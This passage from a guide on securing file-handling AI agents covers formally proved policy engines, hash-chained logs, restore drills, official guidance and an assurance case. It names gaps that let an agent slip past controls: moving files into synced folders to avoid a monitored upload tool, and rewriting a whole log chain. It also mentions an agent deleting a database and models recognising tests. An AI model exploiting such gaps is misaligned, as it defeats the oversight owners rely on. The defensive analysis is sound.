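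The method depends on what the analysts know. An analyst who doesn't realise that a sync program uploads whatever is put in a folder won't list that folder as a sink. Kim and colleagues describe seven features of an agent that affect its security, including its memory, its tools and how trustworthy its input is. A team could use them as a checklist before deciding that its map is complete.

### What a proof covers

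A policy engine is the part of a harness that applies fixed rules to each tool call. Unlike a language model, it can be small and precise enough for its behavior to be proved mathematically. One example is Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules. Its developers have proved that a rule forbidding a request always overrides a rule permitting it, and that the engine refuses any request that no rule permits. The proof covers every possible request, which testing cannot do.

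The proof applies to a mathematical model of the engine. Cedar's developers check that the program customers run matches this model by comparing the answers both give to large numbers of random requests, so the match is tested but not proved.

Suppose the firm uses such an engine to enforce the rule "never upload to a folder that outsiders can open". The contractor could still receive the password list if the engine's copy of the sharing list is out of date, or if the agent moves the file into a synced folder instead of calling the upload tool. The proof doesn't rule out either case, because it assumes the engine's rules and facts are correct and covers only requests that reach the engine. The rule checks by Waghmare and Sufi and the guarantees of label-based designs such as Fides have similar limits.

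### Logs and restore drills

After an incident, the firm has to find out what the agent did, and the agent's own account isn't reliable enough. The harness can keep a log that reveals later changes by adding to each entry a fingerprint that also covers the entry before it. If *eᵢ* is the entry and *H* the function that computes the fingerprint, then

> hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Altering entry 40 changes its fingerprint and every later one. However, a program that can rewrite the whole file could compute a new, consistent chain or cut off the last entries. The harness should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to a place the agent can't write to, such as a separate logging account.

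Logs protected against tampering seem to be uncommon in research on agents. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found few that reported such protection. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tests the full chain from the information an agent reads to the action it takes. They describe their selection as curated, so other work may exist, but a buyer shouldn't assume that an agent's log is protected against tampering.

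An intact log can still be incomplete. The harness records that the agent moved a file into a synced folder, but the upload appears only in the cloud service's records. The firm needs both sets of records, with synchronized clocks. It also has to protect them, because a log that contains full tool results may contain the password list.

A restore drill tests whether the firm can recover from damage. Someone deletes or corrupts files in a test copy, and a colleague tries to recover them with the accounts and instructions that would be available in a real incident. They should record how long this takes, how old the recovered files are and whether later edits survive. PocketOS, the company whose agent deleted its database, at first had only a three-month-old backup to work from, and a drill would probably have revealed that beforehand.

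A drill for the client folder could start with an empty laptop and the external drive. The firm compares the checksums of all 1,000 restored files with the saved list. It should also restore a single contract that a colleague has edited since the backup, because copying back the whole folder would erase the new clause.

### Official guidance

Official guidance can help a firm find gaps in its tests, but it doesn't replace testing. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), guides organisations in identifying, measuring and managing the risks of their AI systems. It is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI, so it sets no acceptable failure rate for an agent that deletes files. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing AI agents.

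OWASP, a software security non-profit, gives more specific advice. Its 2025 list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models includes "excessive agency", giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. OWASP recommends narrower tools, minimal permissions and human approval for actions with serious effects. In December 2025, it added a separate list for agents, which includes hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges. These lists raise awareness of common risks and have no legal force.

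Companies can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. A certificate is therefore no evidence that a particular agent will keep the password list away from the contractor.

### An assurance case for the client folder

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks one broad claim into smaller ones that people can check and dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this form for the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals they shouldn't. It claims that the company has considered the relevant threats. It also argues, separately for reversible and irreversible threats from the use of its models inside the company, that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated. The report lists ways the argument could be wrong,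 including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

The firm in the example could argue that when the agent moves a client folder with the staged procedure, fewer than one task in 100 ends with an unintended change to a file, an unauthorised disclosure, or irreversible damage. The claim applies to one version of the model and harness, the restricted connector described earlier, and folders of up to 1,000 files.

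| Sub-claim | Evidence the firm would need | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent won't make a harmful wrong change | The connector can't share, move or delete; a fixed script deletes only listed files; 300 varied test moves end without an unintended change | The user approves a list that contains the wrong folder |
| The move won't leak data | Uploads go to a private folder; commands have no network access; tests include planted passwords and injections; the user reviews the files before publishing | The agent puts a confidential file in "Share", and the user misses it |
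| The firm can recover from any lost file | Checksums match before deletion; the agent can't reach the backup; a recent drill restored every file | The backup drive fails, or the log is missing when the firm needs it |

The user's review before publishing is the weakest part of the safety argument. Permissions and checksums protect the files from most deletions, even if the model makes a mistake. But permission checks can't identify a confidential discount in an ordinary-looking document, so the second sub-claim depends on the agent sorting 1,000 files correctly or on a person noticing an error.

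If the tests show that the agent puts a confidential file in "Share" in 5% of moves, the user would have to catch more than four out of five of these errors to keep leaks below 1%. That is doubtful, because only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's approval study rejected the dangerous command they were shown. A list of files may be easier to judge than a command, however.

The firm could improve the case by publishing to a folder that the contractor can't open. A misplaced password list would then reach only employees, some of whom still shouldn't see it. Keeping it from the contractor would depend on who the folder is shared with, which the harness can check just before the user publishes.
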